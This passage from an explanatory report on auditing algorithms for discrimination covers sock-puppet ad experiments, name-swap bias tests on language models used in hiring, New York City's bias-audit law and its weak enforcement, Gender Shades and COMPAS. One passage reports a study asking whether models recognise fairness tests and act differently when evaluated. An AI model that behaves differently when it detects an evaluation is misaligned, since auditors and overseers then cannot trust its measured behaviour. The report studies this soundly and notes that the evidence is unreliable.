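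The same court read the Act narrowly again in August 2026, when it ruled on Amazon's attempt to shut down Comet, a browser with an optional AI agent. Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn't Violate the CFAA*, calls this a commonsense technical reading. Techdirt adds that under the ruling a person, not the software agent, does the "accessing", though it may be hard to say which person. An auditor who sends AI agents to pose as users may therefore still be held responsible for what the agents do.

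The remaining legal risk to researchers is mostly from civil lawsuits. X Corp. is suing two nonprofits that scraped tweets to study hate speech, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes appeal judges as sceptical at a hearing in autumn 2026. But even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, list several companies that threatened researchers with legal action, and say that junior academics have the most to lose because they often lack the support of a university legal department.

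### Two early experiments on advertising

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used sock puppets to study the advertisements Google placed on other websites. Their program, AdFisher, opened browsers with no history, so that each looked like a new person. In May 2014 it ran 1,000 browsers in 100 batches of ten. On the page where Google let users edit their advertising profile, it set the gender to female for a random half of each batch and to male for the other half. All the browsers then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected the advertisements on the *Times of India* site.

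AdFisher used the advertisements from 900 browsers to train a classifier, a program that learned to tell the male group from the female one, so the researchers did not have to guess in advance which advertisements would differ. When tested on the other 100 browsers, the classifier was right 93 per cent of the time. To find out whether luck could explain this, AdFisher shuffled the gender labels within batches a million times and recalculated the accuracy each time. The true labels gave far higher accuracy than most of the shuffled ones, which would be unlikely if the gender setting had no effect on the advertisements.

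The strongest clue that a browser was in the male group was a career-coaching service's advertisement for jobs paying more than $200,000. In May, Google showed that service's two advertisements 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the advertisements appeared only 48 times, all to the male group, which was too few for a significant result. Of their five experiments on gender, only the May experiment found a significant difference, and that difference depended heavily on a single advertiser's campaign.

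Random assignment makes it very likely that the gender setting caused the difference in May, but it doesn't show how. The coaching service may have asked for its ads to be shown to men. Google's software may have predicted that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers may have outbid the service to show ads to women. Datta and colleagues declined to blame anyone, since each explanation would make a different party responsible. They personally thought the difference was unjust, but held that no scientific study could prove that it was.

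Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, investigated the mechanism on Facebook by buying their own advertisements for more than $8,500, so they knew exactly what they had told Facebook about the audience. An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advertisement, and Facebook then decides who does by running an auction for each advertising slot. The winner depends on the bid and on how relevant Facebook expects the advertisement to be to the user.

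They first ran the same advertisement to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 per cent of viewers at the lowest budgets and less than 45 per cent at the highest. This fits an earlier suggestion that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with little money loses the auctions to show them advertisements.

Next, the researchers held the budget constant and varied the content. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75 per cent male on average, and one about cosmetics an audience more than 90 per cent female. The picture accounted for most of the difference. When they swapped the pictures partway through a run, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. This suggested that Facebook's software was responding to the picture before users had much chance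 to respond.

To check, Ali and colleagues made ten photographs about 98 per cent transparent, so people saw a white square but the file kept the image data. Among all American users, the audience was still about 60 per cent male for invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects, and about 45 per cent male for those with female subjects. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so an automated classifier is by far the best explanation for the difference.

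Finally, they advertised eleven kinds of job to the same audience with the same budget. The most skewed advertisements for lumber work reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The most skewed for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 per cent female, and the most skewed for taxi drivers reached one that was 75 per cent Black. Facebook reports viewers' region but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, then counted views by region. They repeated each housing test with the regions swapped and still found a racial skew. They did not do this for the job advertisements, so regional tastes may explain some of the racial difference there.

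In their experiment, Ali and colleagues changed the advertisement and measured who saw it. An audit study would instead have changed only a user's race or sex and checked whether the advertisements changed. Their results show that Facebook's delivery system produced very unequal audiences that the advertiser had not asked for, but not whether the system used sex itself or interests that differ between men and women. That difference may not matter to a job seeker who never sees the advertisement, but it separates disparate treatment from disparate impact.

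### Swapping names on language models

Researchers can give a language model the same CV twice, once under a white-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding name, and compare its recommendations on whether to interview the applicant. They could never arrange this comparison with an employer, who might remember the first CV, but the model handles each request with no memory of the other. Such tests combine two of the 2014 designs, since the researcher queries the program directly, as in a scraping audit, but varies the applicant's identity, as in a sock puppet audit.

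Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test in June on fourteen models from eight developers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of CVs for each, making 24,024 pairs per model. Within a pair, only the first and last names differed. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no", and turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could.

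OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with white-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names. Only the white-named applicant succeeded in 953 of the 24,024 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443, which gives a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap in either direction. The two smallest of the nine gaps, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after correction for testing fourteen models.

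Sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku, which showed no significant gap by race. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment, the training developers give models after their initial training on text, first reversed the old bias and later moved the models towards neutrality. The experiment did not test that explanation, and its comparison between generations includes only one older model.

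Many changed decisions cancel out in the net gaps. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. The net gap implies that about 2,180 of those favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Models can also give different answers to identical prompts, even at settings meant to prevent this. This randomness, like random callbacks from an employer, inflates the gross measure far more than the net one.

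Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined whether the form of the question affects such results. Martin Lukk had reported earlier that year that models distributing charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this were generally true, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model by asking in different ways. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test before collecting data. They gave twelve profiles in each field forty different names and asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

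The reversal did not appear, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points on the five-point rating scale, about half of what Lukk had found. After seeing the first results, they decided to enlarge the ranking test, and could then rule out a penalty for Black names greater than about a twentieth of a place. They could not rule out a similarly small penalty in lending or triage. They also allowed the models to declare ties, so a reversal might still occur when a model must rank everyone without ties.

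A candidate's position in the list did matter. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or sex on the rankings was 0.049. The difference between the two is not statistically clear, so position mattered about as much as race or sex, and possibly more. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, describe this as an effect of rating versus ranking, but Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect.

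Gao and colleagues showed the models one candidate at a time, so list order can't have caused the gaps they found. But it could change the outcome for an employer who gives the same model a batch of applications. Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no results are a more direct reason for caution. Across their five models, the average gap between Black and white names in hiring was 0.2 percentage points, and their interval excludes an average gap of more than about half a point in either direction. Gao and colleagues reported gaps of at least one point for four of the later models, including Qwen3.5-397B, which both studies tested.

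The studies used different CVs, names and prompts, and mostly different models, so it is unclear which of these explains why their results differ. None of them found the old preference for white names in recent models. A gap of one or two points in the other direction is better read as a result for one model under one set of instructions than as a fixed trait.

### When changing a name tests too little

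Suppose an employer's program removes names before it scores applications. Swapping Emily for Lakisha then cannot change the score, so the test will find no gap even if the program treats Black applicants badly, and its result is not evidence of fairness. The program could still deduct points for a postcode or a career break, and such a feature is a proxy if it carries information about race or sex. Young and Matthews cite research showing that the prose of CVs can reveal demographic identity even after someone has removed the identifying details.

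An auditor can change the proxy instead. The journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported in 2018 that an experimental Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". An auditor could find such a rule by adding and removing the word, but only if she thought to test it. She also has to decide whether an effect of postcode counts as an effect of race, which again raises Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection about what belongs to the category. Results can also depend on which deliberate signal of race she uses. Young and Matthews describe a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias.

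The evidence on prompt wording is mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their hiring instructions and at first saw a penalty of about a third of a rating point for Black names. But their schedule had given those names weaker applications, and the penalty nearly vanished when they compared the same applications. Other researchers have found that a model's preference for white over Hispanic applicants varied with the prompt. Two paraphrases in one field are too few to settle whether wording matters.

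The choice of model and its settings can affect the answers more than a patient's identity does. Young and Matthews gave medical cases to 17 models in 24 configurations and found no difference between patient groups that remained statistically significant after correction across the whole set. Yet the share of responses that gave the same reference patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 per cent, depending on the model and its settings. They recommend using several names for each group, measuring how often a model changes its answer when nothing else changes, and testing each configuration that people use.

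Outside researchers can rarely follow that last recommendation in hiring. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser explain that these researchers can usually reach a public website, but most have no technical means of querying a company's private hiring system. They instead test a general model with their own prompt. Gao and colleagues' prompt gave only the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement, not a description of the work. A real screening tool would normally have more information. Results may also depend on whether the model's reasoning is turned on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the advantage of Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, though they treat this small test as exploratory.

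Company insiders can test methods closer to those employers use. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, tested a ranking method typical of recruitment software. The method turns each CV and job description into a list of numbers and ranks candidates by how closely the two lists match. The researchers used language models to write 100 basic CVs and then versions that signalled traits such as sex, age or disability. For every trait, the changes in score stayed within the researchers' tolerance, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave some borderline results. This can happen when many candidates have nearly equal scores, because a tiny change in score then moves someone several places. The researchers also warn that a language model asked to add a signal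 of disability may unintentionally make the applicant sound less qualified, which would spoil the comparison.

Finally, a model may recognise the test, as an employer may. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names from four racial groups, the models ranked all four equal every time. In a separate session, the models were asked what the request was for, and in 89 per cent of cases they described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked the applications equal every time when these differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and were just as likely to call that a test of bias. The models may therefore have ranked the applications equal only because they were equally good.

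The measure of recognition was unreliable. When the researchers disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications, only 2 per cent of the models' free answers mentioned fairness or bias. When "a test of fairness" was a multiple-choice option, the models picked it for 70 per cent of the disguised tests, but also for 74 per cent of similar lists with no racial contrast. Vohra and Ravikiran based all their ranking results on the disguised lists because identical applications produced only ties.

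## Comparing outcomes: whether one group is selected less often

Employers keep records of who applied and who passed screening, so an auditor can study hiring software without inventing applicants. She calculates the share of each group that the program passed and compares those shares. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, values this comparison because it can reveal a pattern of disadvantage even if the auditor doesn't know how the program works.

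### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the program passes. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the EEOC calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

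The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) works through an invented example. A program passes 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. When the example divides applicants by both race and sex, white men have the highest rate, at 52.2 per cent. Seven of 17 Native American women (41.2 per cent) pass, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. If the program had passed one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90.

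When groups are small, impact ratios often fall below 0.8 by chance. Suppose a program passes men and women with the same probability, one half, and 20 of each apply. Whichever sex is selected less often will have an impact ratio below 0.8 about 46 per cent of the time. With a thousand of each, this would almost never happen. The problem is worse when there are many small groups and each is compared with the most selected one, because the highest rate often belongs to whichever group was luckiest.

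Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to a large employer, and its program passes 50 per cent of the men and 42 per cent of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.84, above the common threshold of 0.8, but chance could not plausibly produce such a gap among so many applicants. An auditor therefore needs the numbers of applicants and a margin of error as well as the ratio. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. A program that passes 98 per cent of men and 96 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.98 for passes, although it rejects women twice as often as men.

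### Why an experiment can give the opposite answer

A program could score each CV, take five points off if the applicant is a woman, and pass everyone above a fixed mark. If the women who apply score five points higher than the men before the deduction, both sexes pass at the same rate and the impact ratio is 1. An auditor who swapped the names on the CVs would find the deduction at once.

If a program never learns applicants' sex but marks them down for career breaks, swapping the names on CVs will not detect the effect, as with any proxy. The selection rates for men and women may still differ widely, because more women have taken breaks. Comparing outcomes keeps the differences between applicants that matched CVs remove, including those that result from the unequal division of child care.

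### The dispute over controls

The next table shows how the program that penalises career breaks might treat 400 men and 400 women.

| | Men applying | Men passed | Women applying | Women passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken career | 300 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Career break | 100 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| All | 400 | 160 (40%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

The overall impact ratio for women is 0.5. But the program passes half of the people with unbroken careers and a tenth of those with breaks, regardless of sex, so the gap disappears once the auditor controls for career breaks.

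The employer can say that the program treats men and women with the same careers identically. A critic can reply that the penalty for career breaks keeps women out, so controlling for those breaks hides the unfairness the auditor was looking for. Both have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether a career break helps predict how well someone would do the job. *Griggs*, the case about the power company's diploma requirement, was decided on a similar point. An auditor who had compared only applicants with diplomas would have missed the effect of the requirement.

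*Systemic Discrimination*, a 2022 working paper by the economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas, makes the disagreement precise. It defines direct discrimination as treating two people differently because of their group when everything else the decision maker sees about them is the same. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally *qualified* members of two groups, even if their records differ. The paper calls the part of the total that is not direct systemic discrimination, which arises because equally qualified people come to the decision maker with different records.

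Let *A* be the decision, *s* everything the decision maker sees apart from the person's group, and *q* the person's actual qualification. Direct discrimination is *A*(man, *s*) − *A*(woman, *s*). Total discrimination is the average of *A* among men with qualification *q*, minus its average among women with the same *q*.

An audit study estimates direct discrimination, which is zero for the program in the table. Total discrimination also depends on which applicants are qualified, which the table does not show. Suppose half of the applicants of each sex could do the job well, and career breaks are unrelated to ability. The program then passes 40 per cent of the qualified men and 20 per cent of the qualified women, so total discrimination is 20 percentage points, all of it systemic. Suppose instead that everyone with an unbroken career could do the job well and nobody else could. The program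 then passes half of the qualified applicants of each sex, and total discrimination is zero.

A raw gap in selection rates measures total discrimination if the groups are equally qualified. Otherwise, it also reflects differences in qualifications. To separate the two, someone has to decide what counts as a qualification and then measure it. Supervisors' ratings may reflect the supervisors' own prejudices, and rejected applicants have no ratings. An auditor can report the raw gap first, then show how much each control reduces it and explain why that control is relevant to the job. If she reports only the adjusted gap, readers can't see how her choice of controls affected it.

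### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, described a similar gap in his household. New York State's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department had analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women, through either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Men and women with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar outcomes.

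Couples who share their money can have different credit histories. The bank judged each applicant separately, as the law allowed, on factors such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. A wife who had mostly used a card in her husband's name could have much less credit history than he did.

The complaints came from too few households to establish a general gap between men and women. The regulator's data were far better evidence on whether one existed, but the regulator compared people with similar credit characteristics. In Bohren, Hull and Imas's terms, that comparison doesn't show whether women who would repay as reliably as men tend to have equally good credit records. Linda Lacewell, who headed the department, cleared the bank of breaking fair lending law but called the inquiry a reminder that access to credit remained unequal.

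### One program, different applicants

An impact ratio depends on who applies as well as on the program. Suppose another employer adopts the program that penalises career breaks, and half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants have taken one. The program passes 30 per cent of each sex, so the ratio for women rises from 0.5 to 1 although the software is the same. A new advertising campaign that attracts different applicants could have the same effect at the original employer. Combining records from several employers can also hide a gap if the program favours men at one firm and women at another.

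The ratio of women's selection rate to men's also depends on the pass mark. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow normal curves of the same width, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54 per cent of the men and 46 per cent of the women score above the overall median, so a pass mark set there gives a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent of applicants, it interviews about 6 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.66.

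### New York City's required "bias audit"

New York City has made comparing outcomes a legal requirement. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

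The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, she uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own pass marks, so this share may be a poor guide to whom they interview. She may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Leaving out these groups avoids some of the extreme ratios that small numbers produce, but Gerchick and colleagues found that it often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

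The law doesn't require audits to control for other differences between groups, so the audit reports the unadjusted gap in selection rates. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, though the employer may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The audit does not cover disability, age or pregnancy. According to Gerchick and colleagues, an earlier study by Lara Groves and others attributed the narrow focus on race and sex partly to industry lobbying. The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview program's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. A program that was this inaccurate for everyone could still have an impact ratio of 1 for every group.

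The law's data requirements do little to ensure that the figures describe the employer who posts them. Auditors should normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool in actual use, but the records may come from many employers. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' records, and one that has used it only has to add its own records to the pool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

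If there are too few historical records, the auditor may use test data, which the rule defines only as data that are not historical. In one audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither result is evidence of how the tool treats real applicants.

### What employers published

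In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each site. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether these low numbers reflect widespread noncompliance, though they look like it.

The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It can therefore apply to one firm and not to another that uses the same software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation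 because an outsider does not know whether the employer needed one.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits, in 44 reports, that employers and software vendors had published by November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The results are closer than they look because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. An audit that covers every category contains 23 ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 40 per cent of such audits would include at least one.

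For the same reason, the 53 per cent is weak evidence that half of these tools discriminate. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where the groups are smaller. None came from comparing men with women, who usually form the two largest groups. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group did worse than a white one. The rest showed few clear trends in which group did worse. Chance probably accounts for some of them, though the tools may also differ in which groups they disadvantage.

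Missing information about applicants is a more serious weakness. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits they greatly outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could affect a group's selection rate. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *k* passed, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *k*/(*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the higher that they all belonged to it and passed.

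The city's invented example includes 250 applicants whose group is unknown. Depending on which groups they belong to, the ratio for Black applicants, reported as 0.84, could lie anywhere between 0.51 and 1.27. In the most extreme case, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants were distributed among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure falls to 28 per cent. That is still a large share for audits that some vendors cite as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases".

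The published audits may also be more favourable than audits in general. A low ratio does not break Local Law 144, but it could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal case could cost far more. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those auditors also thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

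### Enforcement in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. The Comptroller called enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's hotline posing as complainants, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

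Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so has an interest in strict enforcement. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants and closer checks of posted audits. But it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up ways to find violations without complaints. Since job seekers can rarely tell whether an employer's software falls under the law, enforcement that relies on their complaints is likely to miss most violations.

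As late as August 2026, Cunningham and Witt wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that enforcement could tighten quickly if the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection carried out the recommendations. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department generally under Sam Levine, its commissioner since early in the year. Even strict enforcement of Local Law 144 would not stop an employer from using a tool because its impact ratio was very low. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites complaints about a missing audit, an unpublished summary or a missing notice, but not about an audit's findings.

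Other states have different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, but Cunningham and Witt list no duty to commission an audit. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, draw on New York's law but require notices to applicants and employees instead of a bias audit. Employers there may still want to test their software, because courts can consider the results if someone sues.

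## Measuring accuracy: whether a system is right, and equally right for everyone

New York City's bias audits don't measure whether hiring software picks suitable people. To measure that, an auditor has to check the program's answers on cases where she knows the correct answer.

### Counting two kinds of error

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 200 of them would do the work well, and the auditor somehow knows which 200. The program passes 250 applicants.

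| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 150 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) |
| Unsuitable | 100 (false positives) | 700 (true negatives) |

The program classified 850 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. Its precision is 60 per cent (150 of the 250 people it passed were suitable) and its recall is 75 per cent (it passed 150 of the 200 suitable people). Its false negative rate, the share of suitable people it rejected, is 25 per cent (50 of 200). Its false positive rate, the share of unsuitable people it passed, is 12.5 per cent (100 of 800).

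Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If 800 of 1,000 applicants are unsuitable, a program that rejects everybody is 80 per cent accurate without finding a single good employee. The two kinds of error also affect different people. An employer soon notices when it has hired an unsuitable person, but when the program rejects a suitable applicant, only the applicant is harmed and the employer never learns of the mistake.

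In a disaggregated evaluation, the auditor fills in a separate table for each group. The program's overall false negative rate is 25 per cent, but if 50 of the 200 suitable applicants are over fifty and it rejected 30 of those 50, the rate is 60 per cent for older applicants and 13 per cent for everyone else.

### Equal accuracy without equal outcomes

Disaggregated evaluation rests on the idea that fairness requires equally accurate assessments, though not necessarily the same outcomes. This idea can conflict with the comparison of selection rates. A program could pass men and women at the same rate by selecting the most suitable men and a random set of women. Its impact ratio would be 1, but suitable women would have good reason to complain. Vecchione and colleagues note that people often call unequal accuracy "bias", although it differs in kind from the discriminatory treatment that audit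 studies examine.

Audit studies can rarely measure accuracy, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and invented applicants such as Emily and Lakisha never do the job. An auditor of software can measure accuracy more easily when the correct answer is known whatever the system decides, as with a photograph of a known person.

### *Gender Shades* and the products it tested

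*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face male or female. Existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (80 per cent in one set and 86 per cent in another), so a good result on them might reveal little about accuracy for darker-skinned people. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They judged each person's sex from names, titles and appearance.

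The next table shows the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified in April and May 2017.

| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the portraits and accounted for at least 61 per cent of each program's errors. Dividing the faces by one trait at a time would have obscured this. Face++ was almost perfect on darker-skinned men, but its error rates by skin colour alone, 16.5 per cent for darker-skinned people and 4.7 per cent for lighter-skinned people, would suggest a general difficulty with dark skin.

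The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the South African portraits, where image quality was good and skin types varied most. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and nobody in the other groups. Only about 27 of the portraits showed lighter-skinned women, so the program's true error rate for them could have been as high as 10 per cent, but that is still far below 23.8 per cent.

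The paper appears to swap the terms for precision and recall, which matters when comparing its results with those of other studies. Microsoft's program labelled 89.3 per cent of the women's faces female, which is recall, and 96.5 per cent of the faces it labelled female belonged to women, which is precision. The paper reports the first figure as the positive predictive value, another name for precision, and the second as the true positive rate, another name for recall. The swap does not affect the error rates in the table.

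All three companies released new versions within seven months, and a repeat of the audit in August 2018 found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of darker-skinned women, respectively, and no lighter-skinned men. The contrast suggests that public criticism spurred the three companies named in the first audit to improve, although nobody knows how Amazon's and Kairos's programs had performed a year earlier.

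The new version of IBM's program had an error rate for darker-skinned women of 3.5 per cent in IBM's own replication and 17 per cent in the repeat audit. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 per cent.

Classifying a face as male or female is also a different task from recognising whose face it is. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, tested 189 face recognition programs. When the programs had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. In 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year. An auditor would have to run new tests on the products on sale in 2026, because the figures from 2017 to 2019 are a poor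 guide to their accuracy.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of unequal base rates

An auditor who checks a prediction has to wait for the outcome, whereas the sex of a person in a photograph is known at the time of the test. COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 sold by a company then called Northpointe, predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, the authorities used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with what the defendants did next.

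ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table shows its counts and the resulting percentages.

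| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not arrested again, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Arrested again, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Arrested again, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |

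Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher score. White defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher score meant much the same for both groups, since 63 per cent of the Black defendants who received one were arrested again, and 59 per cent of the white defendants. (ProPublica also wrote that the score was correct 61 per cent of the time, but that is its precision for all defendants. Its accuracy was 65 per cent.)

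Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sets of figures could be correct and that one largely explains the other. Take *n* defendants and let *p* be the base rate, the share who reoffend. The score correctly flags *pn*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Writing PPV for precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

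FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR).

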